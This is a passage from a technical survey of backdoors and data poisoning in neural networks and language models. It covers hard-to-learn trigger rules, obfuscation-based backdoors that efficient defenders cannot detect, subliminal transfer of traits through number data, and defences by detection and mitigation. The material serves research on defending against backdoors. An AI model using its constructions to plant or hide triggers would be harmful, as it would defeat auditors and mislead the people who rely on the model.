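The secret is sixteen 10-bit numbers, or 160 bits, so a few hundred labelled examples almost certainly determine it. Trying all 2¹⁶⁰ secrets is infeasible, but better methods exist. *An Improved BKW Algorithm for LWE with Applications to Cryptography and Lattices* (2015) reports practical results on LWE in 128 dimensions, using a form of Gaussian elimination that handles several positions at once. Its parameters were different, and one-bit labels act like very large errors, so it is unclear how much computation this algorithm or lattice reduction would need here. Kaneko claims only that the rule is hard for gradient-based learners at this length, for the same reason that parity is. The experiment therefore shows that the attacker and defender both fail when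 they use the same kind of learner, but it does not test a rule that is hard for everyone.

Such rules complicate the dichotomy slightly in the defender's favour, because an attacker who relies on standard training may be unable to teach a model a rule that a defender with a better algorithm could find from the same labels. The same is true of large parities.

The dense rule is also easy to extract from any model that really computes it. Suppose an auditor submits a list with 512 in the first position and zeros elsewhere. The sum is 512 times the first secret weight, which is 512 modulo 1,024 if the weight is odd and 0 if it is even, so the response reveals the weight's last binary digit. Replacing 512 with 256, 128 and so on down to 1 reveals the other nine digits. An auditor who recognises the bad response can recover the whole key this way in 160 queries.

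Simple inputs like these can also help a model learn. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues, 2024) trained transformers to add 16 numbers modulo 257. When the training lists were uniformly random, only 1.3% of answers differed from the correct one by at most 0.5% of the modulus. When the training data included many lists that were mostly zeros and the loss function was modified, 99.8% of answers were that close, even though the test lists were still uniformly random. These sums had no secret weights. In an earlier experiment with random secret weights, *SALSA* (2022), larger transformers did not help beyond lists of two numbers, so it is uncertain whether better training inputs would let an attacker install the dense rule.

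### Where the labelled triggers come from

The lemma assumes that the defender already has representative triggers and non-triggers with correct labels. If the trigger is a 128-bit password, as in the earlier example, a defender with ten labelled triggers can look for what the triggers have in common. A defender with none has no realistic chance of finding one by random sampling, and so cannot use the lemma even though it still holds.

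Kaneko states that obtaining triggers is a separate problem, which an attacker can make hard by keeping the triggers rare or disguising them. In practice, triggers may come from red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, or from investigating an incident. If a fraction η of the labels is wrong, the number of examples needed grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2η)², which is 25 for η = 40%. The computing time can grow far more, as noisy parity shows. But a defender who has the model can correct the labels by running each input through it.

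That defender hardly needs to reconstruct the rule, because anyone who can run the model and recognise the bad response already has a classifier as accurate as the backdoor. Piccolo's search also depended on knowing which response to look for. Someone looking for an unknown objective does not know what the bad behaviour looks like, so they can't label examples or start such a search.

Reading the weights directly may avoid this problem. Khilar used the trusted base model and a few clean fine-tuned versions of it to recover parts of trigger phrases, without having any triggers or knowing the bad response. Khilar describes the result as an empirical instance of Kaneko's claim. But the method fails against attackers who know how it works and train the model to evade it.

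The lemma also can't be used to test whether a model has a backdoor, since a defender with labelled triggers already knows that it does. And a defender who reconstructs the rule may still be unable to produce new triggers. For example, an architecture could have a built-in circuit for checking digital signatures and learn from poisoned examples only which public key to accept. If each trigger contains the public key and a signed message, a defender can learn the key from the same examples and recognise every trigger, but only the attacker, who holds the private key, can sign a new one. This backdoor is consistent with the lemma, although an auditor would probably notice such an unusual architecture.

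Repeating the attack can also be expensive. In Kaneko's experiments, the defender only had to fine-tune an available base model. Repeating an attack on pretraining, like that of Souly and colleagues, would mean training a large model from scratch. That is efficient in the formal sense, but most auditors couldn't afford it. If the trigger is a fixed phrase, though, the defender could find it from a few poisoned documents without repeating the attack.

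### Other ways into the model

Kaneko lists six channels through which information about a rule can reach a model:

| Channel | Example | What the argument establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Labels of poisoned data | The three experiments above | A defender with as many examples can reconstruct the rule |
| Secret supplied with the input | A key in the system prompt | A defender with white-box access can read it |
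| Training inputs chosen to fit the rule | Inputs that encode a key | Nothing |
| Random numbers used in training | The Fourier-feature backdoor | Nothing |
| Weights written directly | A signature check added to a finished model | Nothing |
| Outside service | A server that checks each trigger for the model | Nothing, since the rule is not in the model |

According to Kaneko, every known cryptographic backdoor uses a channel other than labels, and no known poisoning attack has made its rule cryptographically hard. In the backdoor designed by Bogdanov and colleagues, for example, whoever trains the model chooses its first layer to fit a secret. Choudhary and colleagues note that poisoning, by contrast, affects the weights only indirectly and can leave recognisable traces in a model's internal representations.

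Labels in this sense also exclude worked intermediate steps. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) proved in *Learning through Internalization* that such steps let a simplified transformer learn a parity that is hard to learn from answers alone.

Training inputs are the open channel most available to an ordinary poisoner, who usually chooses the inputs as well as the labels. Kaneko lets the attacker choose D with knowledge of the rule, but the same D must describe both the training inputs and the inputs used to judge the attack. An attacker could instead train on one kind of input and use the backdoor on another.

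In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) trained an ordinary two-layer network on a parity of 25 secret bits out of 50. The network failed when all the training strings were uniformly random, but succeeded when half of them had each bit set to +1 with probability 98%. The rule it learned also worked on uniformly random strings. In the biased strings, the product of the label and a single bit averages about 0.38 if the bit belongs to the parity and 0.35 if it does not, so gradient descent can identify the secret bits. The attacker does not need to adapt this mixture to the secret.

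If the training inputs can depend on the secret rule, a specially built network can learn any rule that a polynomial-size circuit can compute, by ignoring the labels and decoding a description of the rule from the choice of inputs. Medvedev and colleagues call this a form of cheating and leave open whether well-chosen inputs could teach a standard network just as much. If the inputs cannot depend on the secret, some small circuits remain too hard to learn under standard cryptographic assumptions, even for a learner who can ask for the label of any input. To install such a rule by poisoning, an attacker would have to convey the rule's secret key through the choice of training inputs. An auditor who has the training data can rerun the training procedure on the same inputs, but one who has only collected triggers from the deployed model lacks the information that made the rule learnable.

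## What else can a learner have that an auditor lacks?

A training set can show the steps behind each answer, present easy examples before hard ones, or consist of text that another model wrote. Each of these can help gradient descent learn a rule that it would not learn from random labeled examples. This help gives the learner an advantage over an auditor only if the auditor cannot get the same help.

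### Learning from worked steps

Language models often write out intermediate steps before an answer, called a chain of thought, and developers train them on examples that include such steps. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that steps make parity learnable for a simple recurrent network, which reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward. They illustrate the method with strings of eight bits and a secret set of four. Suppose the set is {2, 3, 5, 8} and the bits are +1 or −1, so that the label is x₂x₃x₅x₈. The worked version multiplies two values at a time:

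| Step | Rule | Value for the string + − − + − + + + |
|---|---|---|
| a | x₂x₃ | + |
| b | x₅x₈ | − |
| Answer | ab | − |

The training text is the string followed by +, − and −. It never names the secret positions.

The answer alone is uncorrelated with every single bit, pair and triple, so a learner can't use it to find the secret set piece by piece. With the steps, the learner can first look for two bits whose product always equals a. There are 28 pairs, and only bits 2 and 3 fit, since every other product matches a just half the time. For b there are 36 pairs to check, because a is now available too, and for the answer there are 45, which makes at most 109 checks in total. With eight bits this saves nothing, as there are only 70 possible sets of four. But with 64 bits and a secret set of 32, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible sets, and the steps reduce the work to about 97,000 checks.

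Each check measures an average, so gradient descent can carry it out. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer that computes each new symbol from a weighted average of earlier ones. The average of two symbols is +1 or −1 if they agree and 0 if they differ, and a fixed function turns this into their product, so the transformer only has to learn which two symbols to average. At the start, all earlier symbols have equal weight. For each pair of earlier symbols, the gradient contains the average, over the examples, of the pair's product times the step's value. This average is exactly 1 for the right pair and close to 0 for the others. Kim and Suzuki prove that, for long enough strings, somewhat more than d² examples of d bits let the transformer learn the parity in one large gradient step.

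This proof relies on teacher forcing, in which the model always receives the correct earlier steps during training, even if it would have got them wrong. After training, it has to rely on its own steps. Wies and colleagues showed that the final error rate is at most the sum of the error rates of the individual steps, so if each of 31 steps fails 0.1% of the time, the final answer is wrong at most 3.1% of the time.

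The experiments agree with the theory. Wies and colleagues trained a standard transformer to compute the parity of a secret set of 16 bits in 32-bit strings. It learned easily when shown the intermediate steps, but without them it had learned nothing after more than 2 million updates. Kim and Suzuki used 64-bit strings, a secret set of 32 bits and 100,000 examples. Their transformer stayed at chance when it saw only answers. When it saw the steps but had to build on its own attempts during training, it improved on the early steps but not on the answer. It learned the parity with teacher forcing, or with a filter that blocked later steps until the earlier ones were reliable.

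Steps that combine more values are harder to learn. In *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, Malach (2023) calls the number of intermediate symbols a task requires its length complexity, and shows that a learner can reduce it by using more computing time. If each step can multiply up to eight values instead of two, a parity over 32 of 64 bits needs only 5 steps instead of 31. But the learner has to search 4.4 billion groups of bits for the first step instead of about 2,000 pairs. Malach also trained a simple network without attention, the mechanism that lets transformers relate distant symbols, to multiply four-digit numbers. With every step of the multiplication written out, it got 96.9% of the products exactly right.

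### From parity to pseudorandom functions

When the labels are correct, an auditor can find the parity by Gaussian elimination without seeing any worked steps. The steps only help gradient descent learn what the auditor can already find. They give the learner an advantage over the auditor only if no efficient method can learn the function without them.

A learner can have training text that shows the intermediate steps of a computation, which an auditor who sees only inputs and answers lacks. Wies and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some functions can be learned efficiently with these steps but not without them. Any function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time has a circuit of polynomially many logic gates. The training text can list each gate's output in order, and each output depends on only a few earlier values. A wide recurrent network can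 learn all of these steps from polynomially many examples. A pseudorandom function with a fixed key has such a circuit, but no efficient algorithm can learn it from inputs and answers alone.

*A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar gap for models that use the same weights at every step, as language models do. In its example, the next bit is 1 if a weighted sum of the last d bits exceeds a threshold. When the steps are visible, each one gives a linear inequality in the unknown weights, so linear programming can find weights that fit them all in polynomial time. No polynomial-time method can learn to predict the answers from the answers alone, provided that a certain class of shallow circuits is hard to learn, which would follow, for instance, from the hardness of factoring certain large numbers.

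Seeing the steps can also reduce the number of examples a learner needs. For some classes of rules, the number needed is proportional to the number of steps T if the learner sees only answers, but grows at most like log T if it sees the steps. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) examines this dependence on T further. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) does so under a stricter standard that counts an output as wrong if any symbol in the chain is wrong.

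Someone who holds the key to a pseudorandom function could write out the steps of the computation for many inputs and train a network on them to compute the function. An auditor who saw only inputs and answers could not tell the answers from coin flips. The first claim has been proved for a simplified network, and the second under cryptographic assumptions. It is a conjecture that ordinary training of a large language model would succeed on a full-size cryptographic function. The experiments by Wies and colleagues and by Kim and Suzuki used parity instead.

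An auditor who sees the steps in the training data can detect the structure too. Suppose one step adds the first input bit to the first key bit, modulo 2. The key bit is 0 if the result always equals the input bit and 1 if it is always the opposite, so a few lines of training data are enough to find it. An auditor with the whole data set can also train a copy of the model.

The finished model also reveals the steps, because it reaches the answer by writing them out and reading them back. An auditor who can read this intermediate text can collect the same kind of examples that trained the model. A developer can withhold the text from outsiders who only query the model, but an auditor with the weights can run the model and record the text. To keep the function secret from that auditor, the developer would have to make the model compute it without legible steps, and none of these theorems shows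 how to do that.

Only someone with the key can write the steps, so they will not turn up in ordinary training data by accident. This gap therefore resembles a planted backdoor more than something a model would learn without anyone intending it. An unpredictable function can also be noticed, since a model that answered ordinary questions seemingly at random would look broken. To stay hidden, the function would have to choose between responses that both seem normal.

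### Helpful inputs and helpful order

Well-chosen inputs can make a parity learnable even without steps, as the biased strings of Medvedev and colleagues showed. *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (2023) explains why such a bias helps. Suppose the label is x₁x₂x₃ and each bit is +1 with probability 90%, so that its average is 0.8. Write each bit as 0.8 + z, where z averages zero. The label becomes

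0.512 + 0.64(z₁ + z₂ + z₃) + 0.8(z₁z₂ + z₁z₃ + z₂z₃) + z₁z₂z₃.

Each secret bit now correlates with the label by itself, and the larger terms build on the smaller ones, as in the staircase functions described earlier. With unbiased bits, 0.8 becomes 0 and only the last term remains. The benefit shrinks as the secret set grows, because the factor, 0.64 here, is 0.8 to the power k − 1 for a set of k bits. For 25 bits it is about 0.005, so the inputs need a stronger bias.

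Biased inputs alone are not enough to learn a parity that also works on uniformly random strings. A 100-bit string with this bias has −1 in about 10 positions, and the number is rarely far from 10. A uniformly random string has about 50, so the network has seen almost no strings like it. *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities* (2023) therefore starts with strongly biased strings and moves towards uniform ones, either gradually or in sharp steps. Such a curriculum, or planned order of examples, can also fail, and the same paper proves a limit for functions called Hamming mixtures when the curriculum does not supply enough strings with the relevant numbers of −1s.

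Even the order of a fixed set of examples can help a learner. In *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023) studied training on a mixture of sparse and dense strings. In some cases, training on the sparse strings first lets a two-layer network learn a parity over a large set of bits in fewer steps than any fully connected network, even a wider or deeper one, needs when trained on the same mixture in random order.

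Correlated inputs can help even more. In *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026) study inputs in which many features are noisy copies of a few hidden bits. Suppose 1,000 features form four groups of 250, each feature copies its group's hidden bit (+1 or −1) with 10% errors, and the label is the product of the four hidden bits. Averaging a group's features reveals its hidden bit almost perfectly, because the average is close to +0.8 or −0.8, with a typical deviation of only 0.04. With 1,000 independent bits, a learner would have to search about 41 billion sets of four. For d clustered features and a fixed number of groups, they proved that a simplified form of gradient descent needs only on the order of (log d)² examples.

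Real data often contain this kind of redundancy. Cornacchia and Massoulié cite estimates that the images in MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, vary in only about 15 independent ways. Hardness results for uniformly random inputs may therefore be a poor guide to what a network can learn from images or text.

These advantages are proved for particular networks and rules, but an auditor may have them too. An auditor with query access can also submit biased strings, and one who has the training examples but not their order can sort them by the number of −1s. The learner keeps its advantage only over an auditor who has to work with whatever inputs arrive.

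### Predicting pseudorandom numbers

Experiments with pseudorandom number generators test how well ordinary transformers find rules in data that look random. A generator starts from a seed and computes each number from the previous state by a fixed rule. The simplest common type is the linear congruential generator, which uses

xₜ₊₁ = (a·xₜ + c) mod m.

With a = 5, c = 3, m = 16 and a seed of 1, it produces 1, 8, 11, 10, 5, 12, 15, 14, 9, 0 and so on. The numbers alternate between odd and even, and their remainders modulo 4 repeat in the order 1, 0, 3, 2, even though the sequence seems irregular. In general, if m is a power of two and the sequence takes as long as possible to repeat, the k lowest binary digits repeat every 2ᵏ numbers.

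Tao, Doshi and colleagues (2025), in *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?*, found that transformers discover this pattern. Their model predicted the next number by copying the lowest digits from an earlier output, going back by the largest available power of two, and then computing the remaining digits. A two-layer transformer reached 100% accuracy for m = 2³² on values of a and c that it had not seen in training. The number of earlier outputs it needed grew roughly as the fourth root of m. A six-layer model also handled new values of m up to 2¹⁶, although the published scaling for these values uses a threshold of 60% accuracy.

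Permuted congruential generators are harder to predict because they scramble the state with shifts and rotations and output only part of it. Tao and Barkeshli (2025), in *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers*, trained models with up to about 50 million parameters on these generators and on truncated ones, which simply drop the lowest digits:

| Task | Size of hidden state | Position in the sequence | Accuracy |
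|---|---|---|---|
| One type of generator per model, 8-bit outputs | 16 bits | 128 | Nearly 100% |
| Several types in one model, 8-bit outputs | 16 bits | 512 | Over 90% |
| Truncated generator that outputs a single bit | 16 bits | 256 | 95% |
| One permuted type, 11-bit outputs | 22 bits | About 1,024 | Over 90% |

For the largest generators, the models needed a curriculum. On a generator with a 20-bit state, a model trained from scratch was only 4% accurate at the 640th number after 75,000 updates. Starting from a model trained on a smaller generator removed the long plateau in training and gave much better predictions. An auditor who only trained models from scratch might wrongly conclude that the sequence had no learnable rule.

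These generators are not cryptographic, so the results do not show that transformers can learn a pseudorandom function. The generators are also small. Permuted generators need about 49 bits of state to pass BigCrush, a demanding set of statistical tests, and a 22-bit generator repeats after at most 4.2 million numbers. The number of outputs a transformer needed grew like half the square root of m. If that trend continued to the 128-bit version in NumPy, a widely used software library, the model would need about 9 × 10¹⁸ outputs.

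A specialist can do far better. Tao and Barkeshli cite an attack by Bouillaguet and colleagues that recovers the state of the 128-bit generator from 64 outputs, using up to 20,000 hours of processor time. The attack requires knowing the multiplier and the scrambling rule, which the transformer has to infer.

Being able to compute a generator is different from being able to learn it. *Transformers in Pseudo-Random Number Generation* (2025) gives explicit constructions of transformers that simulate a linear congruential generator and the more complicated Mersenne Twister. Someone can set the weights by hand to follow such a construction, whether or not training would find it.

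### Shared starting weights

A model can pass on a trait to another model that started from the same weights, through data that never mention the trait. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a set-up in which a developer instructs a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and has it continue lists of numbers such as 845, 778, 982. A student model then trains on these numbers alone. Afterwards, the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and even makes cat puns.

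A short calculation, which is the core of Cloud and colleagues' theorem, explains how this is possible. Suppose the teacher's weights differ from the common starting weights by a small change Δ. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ, where J is the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by a positive multiple of JᵀJΔ. The overlap of this movement with Δ is

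Δᵀ(JᵀJΔ) = |JΔ|² ≥ 0.

The student therefore never moves away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are about. If the teacher acquired its trait in one small gradient step, the student's step either moves it towards the trait or leaves it unchanged to this order of approximation.

Suppose a model has two weights, u and w. Its number output is u + 0.5w, and its preference for cats is w. Raising the teacher's w by 0.2 raises its number output by 0.1. A student that starts from the teacher's original weights and trains only on the number output until it matches the teacher's will raise u by 0.08 and w by 0.04, so its preference for cats rises by a fifth of the teacher's increase.

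The calculation fails if the two models start from different weights, because the student's derivatives then have no particular relation to the teacher's change. It also assumes that the changes are small and that the student sees the teacher's exact outputs, while a language model usually trains on sampled text. The effect has been observed in real language models, and the theorem makes it plausible there but does not prove it.

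Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Schrodi and colleagues found it in Gemma-3-4B-it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. OpenAI does not publish its full fine-tuning procedure, so outsiders can test this explanation properly only on open-weight models. If the explanation is right, the results may not carry over to training that changes all the weights.

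A student model can pick up a trait, such as a favourite animal, from training data in which an auditor sees only numbers. The same numbers may not give another model that trait, so the auditor also needs the student's starting weights to repeat the result. Asking the trained student about its favourite animal can reveal the trait. Screening the data for explicit signs of a trait can therefore miss what a test of the trained model would find.

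### Measuring what an observer can learn

Whether data look random depends on the observer's resources. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, turn this into a measure. They consider all programs that assign probabilities to the possible data within a time limit T. Among these they choose the program P that minimises

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of bits needed to encode the data X using the program. For the best program, the first term is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure available within the time limit, and the second is its time-bounded entropy, the part that still looks random.

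Suppose a generator stretches a random 128-bit seed into a million bits. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed, so by Shannon's measure the output contains only 128 bits of information. Finzi and colleagues proved that, for a polynomial-time observer, a secure generator's output has almost a million bits of entropy but almost no epiplexity, which is the structure such an observer can learn.

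The order of the data also matters. If f is a one-way function that rearranges the set of n-bit strings, an efficient observer can predict f(x) from x but not x from f(x). Finzi and colleagues trained transformers on chess games with either the moves or the final board first. Putting the board first made the games harder to predict, but models with enough computing power learned more structure. Classical information theory assigns the same total information to both orders.

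Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a model's training. Their simpler method adds up how far the loss is above its final value during training. Data that the model cannot learn leave the loss flat, and data with a simple pattern make it fall almost at once, so both score low. This method is crude and can give far too high a score. A parity over 50 bits takes only 50 bits to describe, but a network that guesses 300,000 labels before it suddenly learns the rule would score about 300,000 bits. A more rigorous method measures the gap between a teacher model and a student model at each step, but it usually takes 2 to 10 times as long.

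The definition is limited for hidden rules because it restricts how long the best program may run, but not how long it takes to find that program. If a data set is labeled by a pseudorandom function with one fixed key, a short program containing the key can predict every label quickly. The definition therefore counts the key as structure, even though no efficient learner could find it from the examples. Finzi and colleagues mention a possible variant that considers only the models a given training procedure can reach. That variant comes closer to comparing a learner with an auditor, because the two could get different values for the same data.

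## Can hidden behaviour be caught as it occurs or removed unseen?

A backdoor does harm only when the model receives a trigger, and the auditor can then examine that trigger directly. This gives the auditor more information than they would have when searching a model for unknown triggers. It may also be enough in practice, because whoever runs a model can screen each input and refuse the suspicious ones. Christiano and colleagues describe this task as a game between an attacker and a defender, and call a class of functions defendable if the defender can win reliably.

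### The game

The functions take strings of n bits and answer 0 or 1. Both players know the class F from which they come.

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from D.
3. The attacker sees x* and picks a backdoored function f* from F. It must disagree with f on x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
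4. A fair coin decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input or f* with the trigger. The defender can read the function's full description and draw more inputs from D, and must then accept the input or reject it as a trigger.

A defender who guesses wins half the time. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

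Defence would be impossible if the attacker could choose the trigger. They could take two functions that differ on a single input, use that input as the trigger, and call either function the original. A defender could not tell from the functions alone which one the attacker had altered.

It also matters that the attacker must choose f before seeing x*. Suppose F consists of password checks, each returning 1 on one secret string and 0 on all others. If the attacker could see x* first, they could make f the check for x* and f* the check for some other random string. Replacing f with f* would then remove a backdoor instead of adding one. The defender would always receive a check for a random string and an unrelated random input, and could only guess. Under the actual rules, with uniformly random inputs, f almost certainly returns 0 on x*, so f* has to return 1. The defender wins by rejecting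 any input on which the function returns 1.

### Retraining and voting

The defender's best chance of winning depends on d, the VC dimension of the class (the largest number of inputs its functions can label in every possible way). For password checks, d is 1, because no check outputs 1 on two different strings. Christiano and colleagues proved that a defender with unlimited computing time can win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and that no defender can guarantee more than 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, unless guessing does better. Reliable defence is therefore possible if and only if ε is small compared with 1/d.

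The defender uses the suspect function to label a random sample of inputs, learns a new function from that sample, and uses it to predict the answer on the input in question. A small sample usually misses the inputs where the attacker changed the answer, so the prediction approximates the original f even if the suspect function is f*. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and rejects the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function's answer.

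Suppose d = 1,000 and the attacker changes one input in 100,000. A sample of 1,000 inputs has about a 1% chance of containing a changed one, but it is too small to guarantee useful predictions for a class of this dimension. With a method by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth, the average prediction error is at most d divided by the sample size, or 5% for a sample of 20,000. The chance of contamination rises to about 18%, but voting across independent samples corrects for this. After 300 rounds, the chance that contamination has affected a quarter of the votes is well under 1%.

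Voting doesn't fix the prediction error in the same way, because the method may fail on the same inputs every time. Even with this error, the defender can win at least 85% of games, given enough rounds. This result requires a random trigger, because the 5% error is an average over inputs from D and would guarantee nothing about an input the attacker had picked.

In this example, the defender can win at most about 99.5% of games. To hold the defender to that limit, the attacker takes 1,000 inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way, gives 999 of them a probability of 1 in 100,000 each, and puts the remaining 99% on the last one. The original function labels the 999 inputs at random. If the trigger is one of them, which happens about 1% of the time, the attacker flips its label. The altered function is then just as likely to be an original as any other function, so the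 defender loses half of these games.

### Defenders with limited computing time

The prediction method of Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth takes exponential time, but the defender can instead use an efficient PAC learning algorithm if the class has one. Every efficiently PAC learnable class is therefore efficiently defendable, provided ε is below 1 over some polynomial. Parities are an example, since the suspect function supplies labels without random errors.

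The converse is false, at least in a model where programs can consult a shared table of random bits. In that model, a trigger can be easy to catch even when learning the function from examples is infeasible. Consider a class of 2ⁿ functions with random outputs. No efficient algorithm can learn one of them from examples, but any two disagree on about half of all random inputs, so an attacker who has to stay within the class cannot find a valid f*. In a less trivial version, each function may have one exceptional input with its own answer, and the defender checks whether the input is the exception. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that pseudorandom functions would give a similar example without the shared table.

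Efficient defence is impossible if the class contains all polynomial-size circuits, assuming one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. The holder of its secret key can alter the key so that it still computes the function on every input except one. The correct output on that input looks random to anyone who has only the altered key.

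The original f is an obfuscated program that computes such a function with one-bit outputs. When the attacker learns x*, they puncture the key at x*, write in the opposite of the correct bit, and obfuscate the result to get f*. An intermediate program with the punctured key and the correct bit would compute exactly the same function as f, so obfuscation makes those two indistinguishable. The intermediate program differs from f* only in the bit written in for x*, and the punctured key doesn't reveal which bit is correct, so the defender cannot notice the change from f to f*.

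The attacker here changes the circuit's output on one of its 2ⁿ inputs. The VC dimension is at most the number of bits in a circuit's description, which is polynomial in n, so a defender with unlimited computation would win almost every time. An efficient defender does only negligibly better than guessing, even when given the complete code and the trigger. The white-box backdoors described earlier are hidden in a weaker sense, because the auditor in that setting has never seen a trigger.

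### Defence that reads the mechanism

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. Christiano and colleagues know of no efficient method for learning polynomial-size trees from uniformly random examples alone. But a defender can protect such a tree in about the time it takes to run it once, by rejecting any input on which the tree reads too many different bits.

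For trees with at most 1,000 leaves and a target error of 1%, the defender rejects any input for which the tree reads 17 bits or more. A leaf at that depth or deeper receives less than 1 in 100,000 of all inputs, so 1,000 such leaves together receive less than 1%, and the test rarely rejects an ordinary input.

Suppose that on the trigger the original tree reads j bits and the backdoored tree reads k. Any input that matches the trigger on all of these bits reaches the same leaf in each tree as the trigger, so the trees disagree on that input too. Such inputs make up at least 2^−(j+k) of the total, so if ε is below 1 in 10 billion, j + k must be at least 34. Because the trigger is random, j is at most 16 in 99% of cases. In those cases k is at least 18, and the defender rejects the trigger.

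Christiano and colleagues call such a defence mechanistic, because it uses how a function computes its output. A natural extension to logical formulas would flag inputs that send unusual combinations of values into the formula's gates. Thomas Read found an obstacle to this, using a formula that outputs 1 if the last two bits are both 1 and a backdoored version that differs only on the string 11…10. In its plain form, the backdoored formula contains a part that checks whether the first n − 1 bits are all 1, which almost never happens by chance. He rearranged it into an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so a defender would have to rewrite the formula before the trigger stood out.

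### Removal without detection

A user who only wants a correct answer does not need to know whether an input is a trigger. The randomised addition described earlier works this way, and Vafa explains how to extend it to polynomials. Suppose the correct answer f(x) is a linear function of a list of numbers modulo a large prime, and the model is wrong on at most a sixth of all inputs. To find f(x*), the user picks a random list b and queries the model at x* + b and x* + 2b. Since f changes by equal steps along this line,

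f(x*) = 2f(x* + b) − f(x* + 2b).

Each query on its own is a uniformly random input, so the chance that either of the two answers is wrong is at most a third. A majority vote over many choices of b makes an error very unlikely. For a polynomial of degree d, the user needs d + 1 points on the line, and the method works if the model is wrong on at most 1/(3(d + 1)) of inputs.

Randomised smoothing, a common defence, instead averages the model's answers at points close to x*. It can protect against small changes to an input, but an attacker can defeat it by corrupting the model's answers everywhere near x*, which barely affects overall accuracy. Queries spread over the entire input space avoid this problem.

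In *Oblivious Defense*, Goldwasser and colleagues require that the corrected output be essentially the same whichever accurate model the attacker supplies. The attacker's choice of model then has almost no influence on the result. The correction must also cost less than training a new model, since otherwise the user could ignore the suspect one. They achieve this for three kinds of true function, all with uniformly random inputs:

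| True function is close to | Result | New labelled examples | Learning from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sum of parities with large weights | A complete clean model | Some, to estimate the weights | Only slower methods known in some cases |
| A linear function of n real numbers | One answer at a time | None | At least on the order of n examples |
| A polynomial of degree d in n real numbers | One answer at a time | None | n to a power proportional to d |

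The first case relies on the fact that every function of bits is a weighted sum of parities. With bits written as +1 and −1, the majority of three bits is

½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃.

The Goldreich–Levin algorithm lists all the parities with large weights in a function it can query. A backdoor that changes 0.1% of answers shifts each weight by at most 0.002, so the list contains the same four parities whichever answers the attacker changed. The user then estimates their weights from clean labelled examples and no longer needs the model.

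If every nonzero weight has size at least τ, the guarantee requires the suspect model's error rate to be at most (τ/12)². For the majority of three bits, this limit is 1 in 576. For trees that read at most 6 of 64 bits on any input, τ can be as small as 1/32, which lowers the limit to about 1 in 147,000, and few trained models are that accurate.

With real numbers, the main drawback is that small errors grow. The inputs fill a bounded region, and x* + b might lie outside it. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore choose two points on a random line through x* so that each point, taken alone, is uniformly distributed over the region. In high dimensions, almost all of a region's volume lies near its boundary. For a ball of radius 1 in 1,000 dimensions with x* at its centre, both points typically lie within about 0.001 of the surface and about 0.001 apart. Extrapolating from them back to the centre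 magnifies small errors about a thousandfold.

In this example, the model must be accurate to within 0.00005 on most inputs to guarantee an answer within 1 of the ideal value. The attacker can still control where the answer falls within that margin. If the noise in the true labels is not malicious, a refined method that uses some clean labelled data removes this bias on average and slightly slows the growth of errors. For polynomials, the growth factor is on the order of (nd²)^d, or about 16 million for n = 1,000 and d = 2.

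These methods work only if the true function has structure. If its answers are random, users cannot infer the answer on one input from the model's answer on another, and removing a backdoor takes about as much work as learning the function from scratch. Users can measure a model's accuracy on a modest sample, but they usually have to assume that the true function has the required form. That assumption is plausible for some scientific formulas, but nobody knows of a suitable form for loan decisions or open-ended advice.

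### Mitigation against detection

A user who can compute a reliable answer can compare it with the model's. If only one answer is correct, a disagreement shows that the model is wrong on that input. *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) uses this idea to prove that detection and mitigation are equivalent for classification. In its setting, an honest trainer publishes a model, and an attacker studies it and submits inputs meant to fool it. A defence by mitigation must answer correctly or raise an alarm. Detection therefore also makes mitigation possible, because a defender who can detect bad inputs can raise the alarm on those and use the model's answers to the rest.

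The comparison fails when a question has many valid answers, because two good models will often give different ones. Gluch and Goldwasser built a generative task in which mitigation is possible but detection is not. Every input has a difficulty level k, and a valid answer is another input of level at least k + √k. Answering harder inputs takes more training data, so a model trained on K samples can only reach a level of about K.

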